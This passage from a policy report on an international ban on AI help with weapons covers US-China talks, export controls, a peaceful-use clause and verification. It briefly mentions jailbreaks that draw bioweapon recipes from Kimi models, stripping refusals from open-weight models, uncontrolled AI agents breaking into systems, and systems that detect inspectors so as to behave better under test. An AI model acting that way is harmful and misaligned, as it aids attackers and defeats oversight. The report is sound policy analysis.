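The leaders probably found it easier to agree on human control of military action because that agreement requires nothing of companies. Neither government has to pass a law, test a model or hand over information, and neither military is likely to argue openly for letting machines start a war. A rule on weapons assistance would restrict the armed forces less, but each government would have to regulate its own industry. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Supporters of a ban would have to persuade him that it is a measure against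 terrorism, not a restriction on American business.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Reuters, that meeting will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Those matters have deadlines, so they may leave less time for AI.

### Whether the two sides are afraid enough

The political scientist James Lewis doubts that governments would agree on AI. He thinks an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, a shared wish to act on it, and only a few participants. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, along with leaders' memories of the Second World War, created that sense of danger about nuclear weapons. Lewis sees nothing comparable for AI, and on 31 August 2026 he wrote that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss its risks seriously with the United States.

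History supports him less than it seems to. Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a biological crisis to frighten them. But that example offers little comfort to supporters of a new ban, because the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme when it signed. Shared fear may matter less for getting governments to sign than for getting them to comply.

Less than four weeks after Lewis wrote, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. That counts against his view of China's willingness to talk, although a dialogue to "exchange views" may not be what he meant by serious discussion. The two governments evidently share some fear, mainly of AI agents that get out of control, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and at Australia's Medicare system. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents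 got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes him, includes bioweapons among the dangers the two countries share. But nobody is known to have killed large numbers of people with an AI-assisted weapon, and officials with only a few hours at a summit tend to discuss what has already gone wrong.

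Confidence may help bring about an agreement, as Lewis expects fear to do. Bessent said in May that the United States could seek an agreement because its companies were winning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise thinks that Trump's belief in an American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

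An agreement that depends on one side feeling ahead is fragile, because the feeling may not last. Chinese state media and commentators already claim that Washington asked for the talks because it fears Beijing is gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any deal harder. He thinks the September results may be near the limit of what the relationship can bear, according to VOA.

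Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, he recalls, China carefully proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Both countries could do the same with AI. A threshold set at the abilities of the strongest models would restrict American companies first, and a ban on open-weight releases would mainly restrict Chinese ones. A ban on any model giving expert-level help with a weapon would be harder to skew toward one side, but the two countries would still disagree over how to test published models.

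Some Chinese objections are substantive rather than tactical. Liu Chong, of the Chinese think tank CICIR, has argued for graded responses instead of a red line. These have a practical advantage. With a single line, a government that finds a small lapse in the other country's models must either make an accusation or keep quiet. Graded responses would let it ask for a fix first, and reserve public accusations and penalties for a developer that ignored the request or had known of the problem all along. But every grade needs a definition, and governments have not yet agreed on even one. A treaty could combine the two approaches by forbidding expert-level help outright and grading only the response to violations.

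### Chips

The first attempt at talks failed over American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Officials from the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Kommersant, the Americans wanted to discuss the risks of AI, the Chinese wanted the chip controls lifted, and the Biden administration held no further meeting of this kind.

The chip dispute has continued, but it no longer stops the two sides from meeting. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its rules to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, as CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* reported. Trump and Xi still met three days later. China may also have less reason than in 2024 to demand concessions on chips in return for a safety agreement. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced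 they can buy under licence, because China was building up its own supply, though he had an interest in playing down the harm done by the controls.

Anna Sytnik, an academic at St Petersburg State University, explained to Kommersant which limits she thought realistic. Washington and Beijing might agree on technical measures:

- stricter checks on customers and limits on suspicious middlemen;
- tests of models' most dangerous abilities before release;
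- exchanges of risk assessments on subjects including biological threats and cyberattacks;
- emergency channels between regulators and large companies.

She thought compulsory reporting of new systems and limits on computing clusters, chip supplies or the size of training runs were much less likely. Americans might see such limits as giving up their lead, and Chinese officials might see them as an attempt to make that lead permanent in the name of safety. She thought compliance would probably be weak even with the softer measures.

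Sytnik's distinction favours a ban on weapons assistance, since governments can require account checks and refusals without regulating chips. It helps less with open-weight models, whose users have no accounts to check. Her doubts about compulsory reporting also matter, because an incident channel works only if companies tell their governments what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would both first need domestic rules requiring this.

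### The tests of Kimi K2.5

American critics often point to the Kimi models as proof that Chinese developers would not obey a ban. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a recent risk evaluation found Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help making biological weapons. American security companies say that people can trick Kimi models into giving recipes for such weapons, according to *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times.

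The findings are plausible, but they measure how often a model refuses, not how much it helps. A chatbot that gives a wrong recipe fails the refusal test without making anyone more dangerous. Security companies also sell protection against the risks they describe, so a treaty body would want to run its own tests.

Leading American chatbots have weak safeguards too, as the novices in Zhang's trial found. A Shanghai laboratory published the very low refusal rate of one version of Alibaba's Qwen, so Chinese researchers seem willing to report unflattering results about Chinese models.

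The more serious problem with Kimi K2.5 is that its weights are open, so a moderately skilled user can remove whatever refusals it has. Weak refusals mostly help people without that skill, but they still matter because those are the people a rule on private actors is meant to stop. Testing refusals alone would therefore be a poor way to compare the two countries' compliance.

MacCarthy and Schonander rightly treat the results as a reason to negotiate. Anyone who wants to attack Americans can download Chinese models, so Washington can't solve this problem by regulating its own companies. Bessent drew a different conclusion in November, when he called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A lead may help defenders find software flaws first, but it doesn't stop a poisoner from downloading a free model.

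China has regulated generative AI since 2023, and AFP reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, so Trump is wrong to claim that the country has "no guardrails" on AI except that whatever Xi says goes. If Beijing required published models to pass a weapons test, it could probably enforce the rule on its own companies faster than Washington could on American ones.

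### What unofficial talks have achieved

Experts from the two countries have kept talking when their governments did not. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings "Track II". The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, it helped prepare the ground for the Geneva meeting. In 2026 Brookings published a report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors who use AI. The scientists' dialogues that produced the Beijing red lines are also Track II, as is the work of the American and Chinese specialists who recommended safety tests for biological models.

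Expert groups agree more easily than officials because their members don't have to enforce anything. Their agreement may count for little once officials take over, as in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation came to talk about chips. The experts are most useful for preparing definitions. If a president wanted to add a line about biological weapons to a joint statement on short notice, his staff would need a text that scientists in both countries had already accepted.

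MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that official experts compare the best ways to test whether models help with biological or chemical weapons. This would be a sensible first subject, and Bessent's plan to exchange test methods could include it. Sharing these methods would carry a risk for both sides, because attackers could also use a list of questions that defeat a model's safeguards.

Former American officials also argue that official talks are useful because they let Washington learn about China's progress and weak points, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to tell the Americans as little as possible.

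### Russia

Russia belongs to both the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and has less to lose from a rule on AI companies than the United States and China, which lead the industry. Lewis calls Russia's thinking on AI risk unclear. Distrust of Russia is also a large obstacle. Britain and its allies hold Russia responsible for the Novichok attack in Salisbury, so they would be asking a government they accuse of using a chemical weapon to promise not to help others with such weapons.

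The closest Russia has recently come to a commitment is the declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued together in Shenzhen. In it, the three leaders repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

According to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, citing the *South China Morning Post*, officials from the three countries discussed the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons before the summit, and a source described it as an area where they might agree. The final declaration doesn't mention AI, either because the three couldn't agree on the wording or because they ran out of time.

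Putin praised the meeting and called for more like it, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. The promised dialogue could in principle cover AI help for people who want nuclear weapons, but that would be a strange place to start, because private groups lack fissile material and AI can't supply it. Biological weapons are more urgent, and the declaration leaves them out.

Russia's agreement matters most in the Security Council, where it can veto any resolution extending Resolution 1540 to AI. A treaty among the countries with leading AI developers could start without Russia, though criminals in Russia could still use any model available for download.

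### Britain, the European Union and the Seoul signatories

Western governments have gone furthest on paper, in the Seoul statement. But the main statement from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not include the thresholds the Seoul ministers had hoped for. China and the EU signed it, while the United States and Britain declined.

The EU would probably find a ban easiest to accept, because its law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and its Code of Practice counts CBRN weapons among them. A treaty would require foreign competitors to do what companies must already do to sell in Europe. Britain has led work on commercial hacking tools, and its AI Security Institute's tests could help define the rule. Neither hosts as many leading developers as the United States, so their signatures would not determine whether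 a ban worked.

In November 2026 the United States led nine partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and India, in signing the San Francisco Declaration, which deals with AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. All ten except Qatar had supported the Seoul statement two years earlier. No EU member signed. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

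The same countries could agree on a ban among themselves, and the campaigners behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would accept a group of willing states as a start. Members could promise to test models for weapons assistance and to prosecute companies that knowingly provided it. They would have to keep the ban separate from the supply-chain declaration, or China would probably see it as another attempt to contain it.

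The United States is the least certain member of any such group. The Biden administration supported the Seoul statement, but Trump has not adopted the idea of common thresholds. Bessent's May protocol suggests that some Trump officials see value in a narrow rule on private actors, so the wording should stay narrow at first and leave state programmes to the conventions that already forbid them.

### Where a first agreement could come from

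Lewis thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin because agreement gets harder with every participant, and he expects Russia, Europe and perhaps India to want to join the talks anyway. The UN's main forum on AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 and which plans to hold its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Governments designed it to exchange views on civilian AI, and it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. They could use it to explain a rule on chatbots helping terrorists to countries that had not helped write it, but probably not to draft one.

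The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is more promising because it already exists on paper. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides the incidents it might cover into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. The two governments could add a third kind, in which a developer discovers that someone in the other country is using its model to work on a weapon.

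Suppose an American company closes the account of a user in China who had been asking how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The company may tell the FBI, but the September texts don't require anyone to tell the Chinese police. If the user belongs to a cult, both governments want him arrested, and a phone call to the Chinese police would reveal only some information about how the company caught him. A Chinese company that noticed a similar user in Ohio could likewise alert the American authorities.

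If the user works at a state laboratory, the channel is useless, because the American government would be warning the people it suspected. It would have to raise the case as a possible breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which it could do without the channel. The company often won't know whether the user works for the state. American officials would therefore need to decide case by case whether to call, and Chinese officials would notice which kinds of case they never heard about.

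The United States and China could promise to tell each other when either learns that a private person in the other's territory is using AI to make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. This is much less than a ban. The two governments could announce it in one sentence, and companies would not have to withdraw any models. To keep the promise, each government would need companies that look for such users and are legally required to report them, so it would have to pass some of the same domestic rules that a treaty would require.

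## Why do developing countries fear such a ban?

The United States and China could exchange warnings about dangerous users on their own, but a worldwide ban would need many more governments. Most parties to the biological and chemical weapons treaties are developing countries. None of them appears to have defended AI help with weapons, and India and Nigeria both supported the Seoul statement. They worry about how much richer countries might withhold in the name of a ban. Most of the evidence for this worry comes from a fifty-year argument about laboratory equipment, chemicals and export licences, and little of it concerns AI directly.

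### The bargain in the weapons treaties

Each of the main weapons treaties contains a peaceful-use guarantee, a promise that the ban will not restrict civilian science, trade or cooperation. Under Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), parties must facilitate, and have a right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development when carrying out the treaty.

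Much of this wording came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In the 1971 BWC negotiations, a group of non-aligned states, including Brazil, proposed adding a duty to cooperate in developing and applying biology, which met little opposition. The promise gave countries that had never wanted biological weapons a reason to join.

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination". Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is the most specific of the three about trade. Parties may not keep restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful chemistry and conflict with their treaty obligations, or use the convention to justify measures it does not provide for or permit. The convention's 193 parties planned to discuss cooperation in non-military chemistry at their annual conference in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW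 kicks off conference in The Hague*.

### The quarrel over export controls

The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after Iraq had made chemical weapons with ingredients bought through ordinary trade. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* describes it as an informal association of 42 countries and the European Union that coordinates its members' export controls. Companies in member countries need a licence from their own government to export certain equipment, chemicals or pathogens.

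Members take on no legally binding obligations, and the WTO describes their cooperation as a way to meet duties they already have under the two conventions and Resolution 1540. Australia's foreign ministry says the controls should not impede normal trade for legitimate purposes.

Countries outside the group object that its members decide what to control and whom to refuse, while the buyers have no vote. Brazil, South Africa, Iran and Pakistan are outside it. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on these meetings since 2006, writes in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) that some delegations go further. They hold that economic sanctions, which they call "unilateral coercive measures", and refusals to license peaceful goods are incompatible with Article X.

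The Non-Aligned Movement's *Measures for full, effective and non-discriminatory Implementation of the Article X* (2013), which Iran submitted for the group, states the demand in its title. According to SIPRI, Mozambique has asked more modestly for agreement on practical steps, including help with economic and technological development. Sharma (2025) reviewed what governments of the Global South told the current BWC talks and found that the two main points of contention were Article X and the system of confidence-building measures, under which parties report each year on relevant laboratories and activities.

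Developing countries want different things. India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so it now both controls exports and asks for equal treatment. South Africa has focused on who pays for cooperation. Brazil joined China and Pakistan in a statement on science in 2025, but its ambassador chairs the talks and often urges everyone to compromise. For the August 2026 session, Iran submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities.

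Outsiders can't easily judge how much harm the controls do. Australia Group members tell one another which export licences they have refused but don't publish a list, so outsiders can't count how many vaccine factories had to wait for a fermenter. Similar secrecy would make it harder to win support for an AI ban, because a laboratory refused access to a model would also struggle to show that the refusal was unreasonable.

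### How it carries over to AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so in practice those companies and their governments would decide which abilities were dangerous and which users to trust. A government in Africa or South Asia could see this as another Australia Group with even fewer members.

AI models are the easiest thing to withhold. In mid-2026, a US directive based on American export law disabled two Anthropic models, and an international ban would give such orders a second, more respectable justification. The United States also limits sales of advanced chips, mainly for strategic reasons, and it could start to describe a refusal to sell them as compliance with a weapons treaty.

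Poorer countries also have a complaint about data, which they often supply. The World Health Organization (WHO) is running talks on how countries should share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and what vaccines, tests and medicines they should get in return. Algeria, speaking for the African Group, insisted that access and benefits must be inseparable, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Indonesia, speaking for another group, said countries did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic. A country would have a stronger version of the same complaint if it sent in virus samples and its scientists were then barred from using the AI model trained on them.

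Chatbot refusals and filters on design tools may affect developing countries most from day to day, because they stop vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A virologist in Boston can ask a colleague or use a well-known employer's name to apply for vetted access, but one in a country with only a few virologists may depend much more on the chatbot.

When a commercial model refuses a request, users usually turn to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did when commercial systems would not help it analyse an attack. A ban that also stopped companies from publishing capable models would remove this option. These concerns are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often refusals delay disease research in poorer countries.

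The closest direct evidence comes from the UN's cyber talks, where governments have insisted that controls on hacking tools should not restrict developing countries' lawful uses. They would presumably say the same about controls on a model that helps to design vaccines.

### The bargaining in Geneva

Governments are already renegotiating the biological version of this bargain in the BWC Working Group, which the 2022 review conference set up. The group has seven topics:

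- cooperation and assistance under Article X;
- developments in science and technology;
- confidence-building and transparency;
- compliance and verification;
- national laws and other implementation;
- help for a country attacked with biological weapons;
- organisation, staff and money.

The BWC Working Group must also recommend two new bodies, one to organise cooperation and one to review scientific developments. Guthrie notes that neither is likely to be adopted without the other. Under the group's mandate, reproduced in its draft report, every measure should support cooperation, research and development, "avoiding any negative impacts". Any AI rule the group proposed would have to meet that standard. The October 2025 draft also proposed an international laboratory network, a biosecurity education network and fellowships.

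The group failed to finish in December 2025. Delegates reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed about half the text, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). They spent almost the whole last day on the cooperation body. The annual meeting of all the parties, scheduled for three days, opened and closed on 15 December. It could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025).

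Progress was faster in 2026. Delegates had at least informally agreed on 75% of the text by February, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and on 93.5% by the end of the August session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of the text binds anyone until delegates agree on all of it. Most of the remaining disputes are old.

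| Dispute | One position | The opposing position | Where it stood in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused exports and sanctions | Some importing countries want to challenge refusals | Exporters want the final say | Partly agreed, by recalling what earlier conferences had said |
| Paying for cooperation | South Africa preferred compulsory shares of a budget | Canada and Sweden insisted on voluntary gifts | The draft had moved to voluntary gifts; the United States objected to money from donors that are not parties, such as the EU |
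| What verification should cover | Some want it to include Article X | The United States wanted only the ban itself and the duty to destroy weapons | Mostly agreed, using wording from the ban |
| Choosing scientific advisers | Niger and many others wanted fair geographical representation | The United States alone would not agree | Unresolved when delegates discussed it |

Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, so it would be unfair to blame developing countries as a group for the delay. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which it had no support. Russia spoke more often than anyone else in December 2025, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted a better text or was trying to use up the time. The United States also resisted several points in 2026. India and Pakistan led small groups that looked for compromises.

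AI has had a minor part in these talks. When the chair, Frederico Meyer, raised AI-designed viruses in August, he also spoke of opportunities for medicine. A year earlier, some delegates had asked for "technology-agnostic" wording that would not become outdated, so the delegates' report is unlikely to include a clause on AI models. The proposed science body offers a better route, because delegates have provisionally agreed that it could set up temporary expert groups at 60 days' notice, and one of these could study biological AI models. Its members would come from many regions, so developing countries would help to define the danger before anyone wrote a rule about it.

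The working group has one session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before the review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask openly whether another forum would be better for this work. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. If the work moved there, developing countries would face stronger controls without any promise of something in return, so they have good reason to want a deal in December.

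Small delegations are another difficulty. Some had only one person for most of the August session and could not follow several small groups at once. An AI treaty would require more technical knowledge than most of these talks, and a government that can't send anyone who understands the models would have good reason to distrust the text.

### What supporters of a ban can answer

Lawyers would point out that the peaceful-use articles are subject to the bans. Article IV of the NPT protects peaceful use only "in conformity with" the treaty's non-proliferation duties, and Article X of the BWC concerns exchange for peaceful purposes. SIPRI reports that states that see the BWC mainly as a disarmament treaty deny that it obliges them to transfer any particular technology.

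No treaty entitles a laboratory to a particular company's model, and Resolution 1540 requires export controls. But few developing countries need to claim such a right. Their better complaint is that the seller alone decides whether the buyer's purpose is peaceful, and doesn't have to explain the decision.

An engineered epidemic would do the most damage where hospitals and vaccines are scarce, so poorer countries have a strong reason to want a ban. They have an equally strong reason to want good tools for their laboratories. Guthrie argues that a country better able to handle natural disease is also less vulnerable to deliberate disease, and that nobody is safe from a highly transmissible disease unless every region can deal with it. A ban that weakened disease research in Africa could therefore make a biological attack more damaging everywhere.

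Supporters can also offer to include terms on access in the ban. This is the most promising reply, though developing countries have heard general promises before. In 2011 the BWC's parties created a database to match offers of help with requests, and several delegations say governments underuse it. Guthrie judges the new cooperation body by whether it brings in money that donors would not have given anyway, and he was struck by how few delegates asked about that.

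If an AI treaty imposed its restrictions at once and left access to AI for a later annex, poorer countries would have nothing left to bargain with. The WHO's pandemic talks show how long such a delay can last. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the system for sharing pathogens and benefits. Nine rounds of negotiation since July 2025 have not settled it, and the new target is May 2027, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

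Even with no treaty, companies and their home governments can already withhold a model from anyone, without a reason or a deadline. A ban with firm rules on access would leave a laboratory in a poorer country better off than it is now, though a ban that lacked such rules would probably leave it worse off.

### A peaceful-use clause

The first paragraph of the clause below is taken from Article XI of the CWC, and the rest is meant to be more precise than Article X of the BWC.

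1. This treaty does not restrict peaceful uses of AI, and no party may cite it as grounds for a restriction that it does not require or permit.
2. If a developer restricts a model because of this treaty, public institutions in every party may apply to use it on the same terms as institutions in the developer's own country.
3. The developer shall answer within 30 days, or within three days during a serious outbreak, and shall give reasons for a refusal.
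4. A refused applicant may ask a panel of scientists from all regions for advice, and the developer's government must reply to that advice in writing.
5. Where direct access would be unsafe, the developer shall offer supervised use. Applicants keep control of the data they submit.
6. The parties shall pay for a fund, in fixed shares, to cover poorer applicants' computing and security costs.

Suppose a public laboratory in a low-income country is working on a vaccine against a local haemorrhagic fever. It wants to use an American company's restricted model to predict which mutations would help the virus escape immunity. The same prediction could help an attacker, so the company has good reason to be careful.

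Under a ban with no such clause, the company's safest choice is to refuse, because it earns little from the laboratory and could be prosecuted if something went wrong. With the clause, the company must apply the same checks it would use for a university in Ohio and reply within a month. If it finds that the laboratory has no security officer and shares passwords, the company can offer sessions in which its own staff review each request, while the fund pays for training. If the fever starts to spread, the laboratory gets its answer in three days.

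To use the model, the laboratory may have to upload unpublished sequences from its patients to a server in another country. Without the protection in the paragraph on data, the company could train its next model on those sequences and then restrict access to that model too.

The clause works less well if the company refuses because of a secret warning from its government. The panel can't examine the warning, and Washington would never let foreign scientists order the release of a sensitive model. The panel's advice can only embarrass a government into reconsidering. That is weaker than the appeal many importing countries would want, but more than they can now expect when a supplier refuses them.

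The clause would not help a laboratory in a country under American sanctions. Its first paragraph would stop the United States from using the treaty as a reason to refuse a sale, but American sanctions law would still forbid the sale. Iran would rightly say that the clause leaves out its main grievance. But the United States would not join a treaty that overrode its sanctions, and without the United States the treaty would lose many of the models that other countries want to use. Negotiators would do better to leave sanctions out and accept that Iran may object. That possible objection is a reason not to negotiate the ban in a forum where any one government can block it.

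## How could anyone check that states comply?

A laboratory that applied for a restricted model under the peaceful-use clause would know after 30 days whether the company had answered. It is much harder to find out whether the company's government is keeping its side of a ban, because most of the evidence sits on private servers or in government buildings. Verification, the collection and assessment of evidence on whether parties keep an agreement, would have to cover five duties:

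1. Each state passes laws against AI help with weapons and enforces them.
2. Its developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
3. The safeguards on those models work.
4. Developers don't openly publish models that fail the tests.
5. The government doesn't keep a secret model for weapons work.

### Laws and tests

Foreign lawyers can read a state's published laws, but a quick reading may mislead. Ireland's nuclear weapons act looks adequate, for example, but its reach depends on whether "transfer" includes sending a file. A reviewer could give the justice ministry a hypothetical case, such as a company that keeps serving an account after a police warning, and ask which section prosecutors would use.

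Enforcement is harder to judge. Very few people try to make these weapons, so even a country that enforces its ban diligently may have no court cases to show. It would be more useful to check whether a named agency is responsible for enforcement, whether its staff understand AI models, and how quickly it answered the last foreign request for help.

Several large developers already publish accounts of their tests, usually without the details that would help an attacker. Anthropic went further with its February 2026 risk report. SecureBio, the non-profit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, reviewed the unredacted section on chemical and biological risks and called its review the first of its kind, according to the digest Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. An outside reviewer can report whether the tests took place and whether the company's conclusions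 follow from them, without revealing the test questions. A treaty would need to make such reviews compulsory, since a company with something to hide would not volunteer for one.

The reviewer also needs to know that the tested model is the one customers use. To show this, a developer can compute a "hash" of the model at testing and again at release. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. The two codes may differ without fraud, since a developer may retrain a model after testing it, as Amazon did, but the last version tested should match the version released.

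### Safeguards

Anyone with an account can check whether a public chatbot refuses forbidden requests. The number of requests needed depends on the failure rate the treaty accepts. If the limit were one failure in 100, an inspector who sent 300 forbidden requests and saw them all refused could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. For a limit of one in 10,000, the same confidence would take about 30,000 requests, all refused. Both figures assume that the inspector's requests resemble an attacker's, so inspectors would have to try jailbreaks too.

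*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, briefly describes other limits of testing public products. The tests miss any model that is not public. A dishonest developer might recognise inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and give them a better-behaved system, though this could be difficult. An inspector who gets a harmful answer can't tell whether the safeguards were always weak or someone later removed them through further training.

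Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by giving its diesel cars software that recognised a test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. Inspectors could similarly test chatbots through accounts that ordinary customers had opened in several countries and languages. This would break the company's terms of use, and possibly the law, so the treaty would have to protect the inspectors.

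### Published models

Open-weight models are the easiest to inspect, because any government can download one, remove its refusals and test it without asking permission or risking that the developer has substituted a safer version. A country that let a company publish a dangerous model would therefore probably be found out. But by then there might be thousands of copies, which makes this kind of release the hardest to reverse.

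Developers would therefore have to test a model before publication, with its refusals removed and after some retraining, and give the results to their own regulator. The regulator could then notify the other parties a few weeks ahead and let one of their institutes repeat the tests. Companies that publish a new model every few months would dislike the delay, and a rival state's institute would learn something about the model before the public did.

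Suppose a model passes every required test, and a year later someone finds a cheap way to retrain it that makes it far better at designing viruses. Nobody broke a rule by releasing it, and a treaty that punished the developer's country would frighten every government whose companies publish models. It would be fairer to judge the release by the tests required at the time. The country would still have to warn the others and ask hosting sites to remove the model, which would stop casual users but not anyone who already had a copy.

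A government could also leak a dangerous model and claim it was stolen. If a stranger uploads a modified copy anonymously, there may be no country to blame. Developers should therefore have to report a theft within days and keep records that would show how it happened. Investigators could then at least ask why a company had no logs for such a valuable file.

### Secret government models

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computing power, because the chips are expensive and leave traces. Baker and colleagues start from a framework that nuclear inspectors use. Governments would check that each country uses its declared computing power as claimed and has no hidden data centres. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit the weaker check, so inspecting declared centres thoroughly achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones.

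They describe six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things such as power use;
- whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Equipment-based methods will probably be easy to evade until much more research is done. Methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

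All this applies to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, the scale at which companies build leading models. A weapons laboratory needs much less computing power, because it could download a published model and retrain it on its own secret data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military purposes.

Even the strict draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably miss such a laboratory, because it would let anyone keep up to the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen chips are plenty for retraining a small biological model.

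Measuring computing power also doesn't show what a model has learned. A training run on virology could use as much computing power and electricity as one on poetry. The more ambitious devices in Baker's list would also let inspectors examine the data and code, but they need the most research.

Insiders remain the most likely source of evidence that a state is breaking a ban. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, but Western governments did not learn its true extent until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A ten-person team retraining an AI model would be easier to keep secret.

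Evidence from a distance can also be wrong. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. He describes the suspected weapons as biological, but the American accusation was about an ingredient of nerve agent. Many people have since doubted the evidence. An ordinary computer room would be even easier to mistake for a weapons project, because nothing on the outside distinguishes the two.

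### Chemical and nuclear inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit to check. By 2023, the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. A party may demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, but no government is known to have used this right. Syria shows the limits of relying on declarations. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using sarin and chlorine.

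Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of tracking a scarce material that they can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses seals, cameras and samples to check a country's records of uranium and plutonium against what is there. Iraq passed these checks while running a secret programme at undeclared sites, which inspectors discovered after the 1991 war. The agency then designed an additional agreement that lets its inspectors visit more places and look for traces of undeclared work.

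Inspectors can't take stock of AI models as they do of plutonium, because models aren't physical and anyone can copy them in minutes. Nuclear inspection procedures would be easier to adapt. Developers could declare every model above an agreed level of ability, and inspectors could visit at short notice to compare the declaration with the company's test records. Refusing to admit them could itself count as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was inside.

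### The protocol of 2001

From 1995, governments negotiated a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that was meant to give biology something similar. Each party would have declared its biodefence work and certain laboratories and production plants. A new international organisation would have visited some of them, asked for clarification about odd declarations, and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets.

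Both objections would come up again over AI. Honest countries would declare their companies and receive inspectors, while a cheating state would leave its army laboratory off the list. This is a real weakness, but a civilian cover like Biopreparat's can also make cheating easier to detect. Under such a protocol, the Soviet Union would have had to declare some of Biopreparat's plants or explain why it had left them out, and visitors might or might not have noticed that something was wrong.

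Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, writes that governments still resist a biological inspectorate partly because inspectors could expose the data of drug and biotechnology companies. AI companies guard their model parameters at least as carefully. Before they discuss inspection rights, negotiators would therefore benefit from having a way to test models without revealing those parameters.

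### Reports and peer review

Reporting under Resolution 1540 is much less demanding. Governments send a Security Council committee reports on their laws, and most have sent at least one. The committee compiles the reports into tables but does not treat these as a measure of compliance, and it has no inspectors. This is a weak check, but it is cheap and already exists. The committee could ask every government which of its laws covers a company that knowingly lets its AI model help a weapon-maker, and many might be unable to name one.

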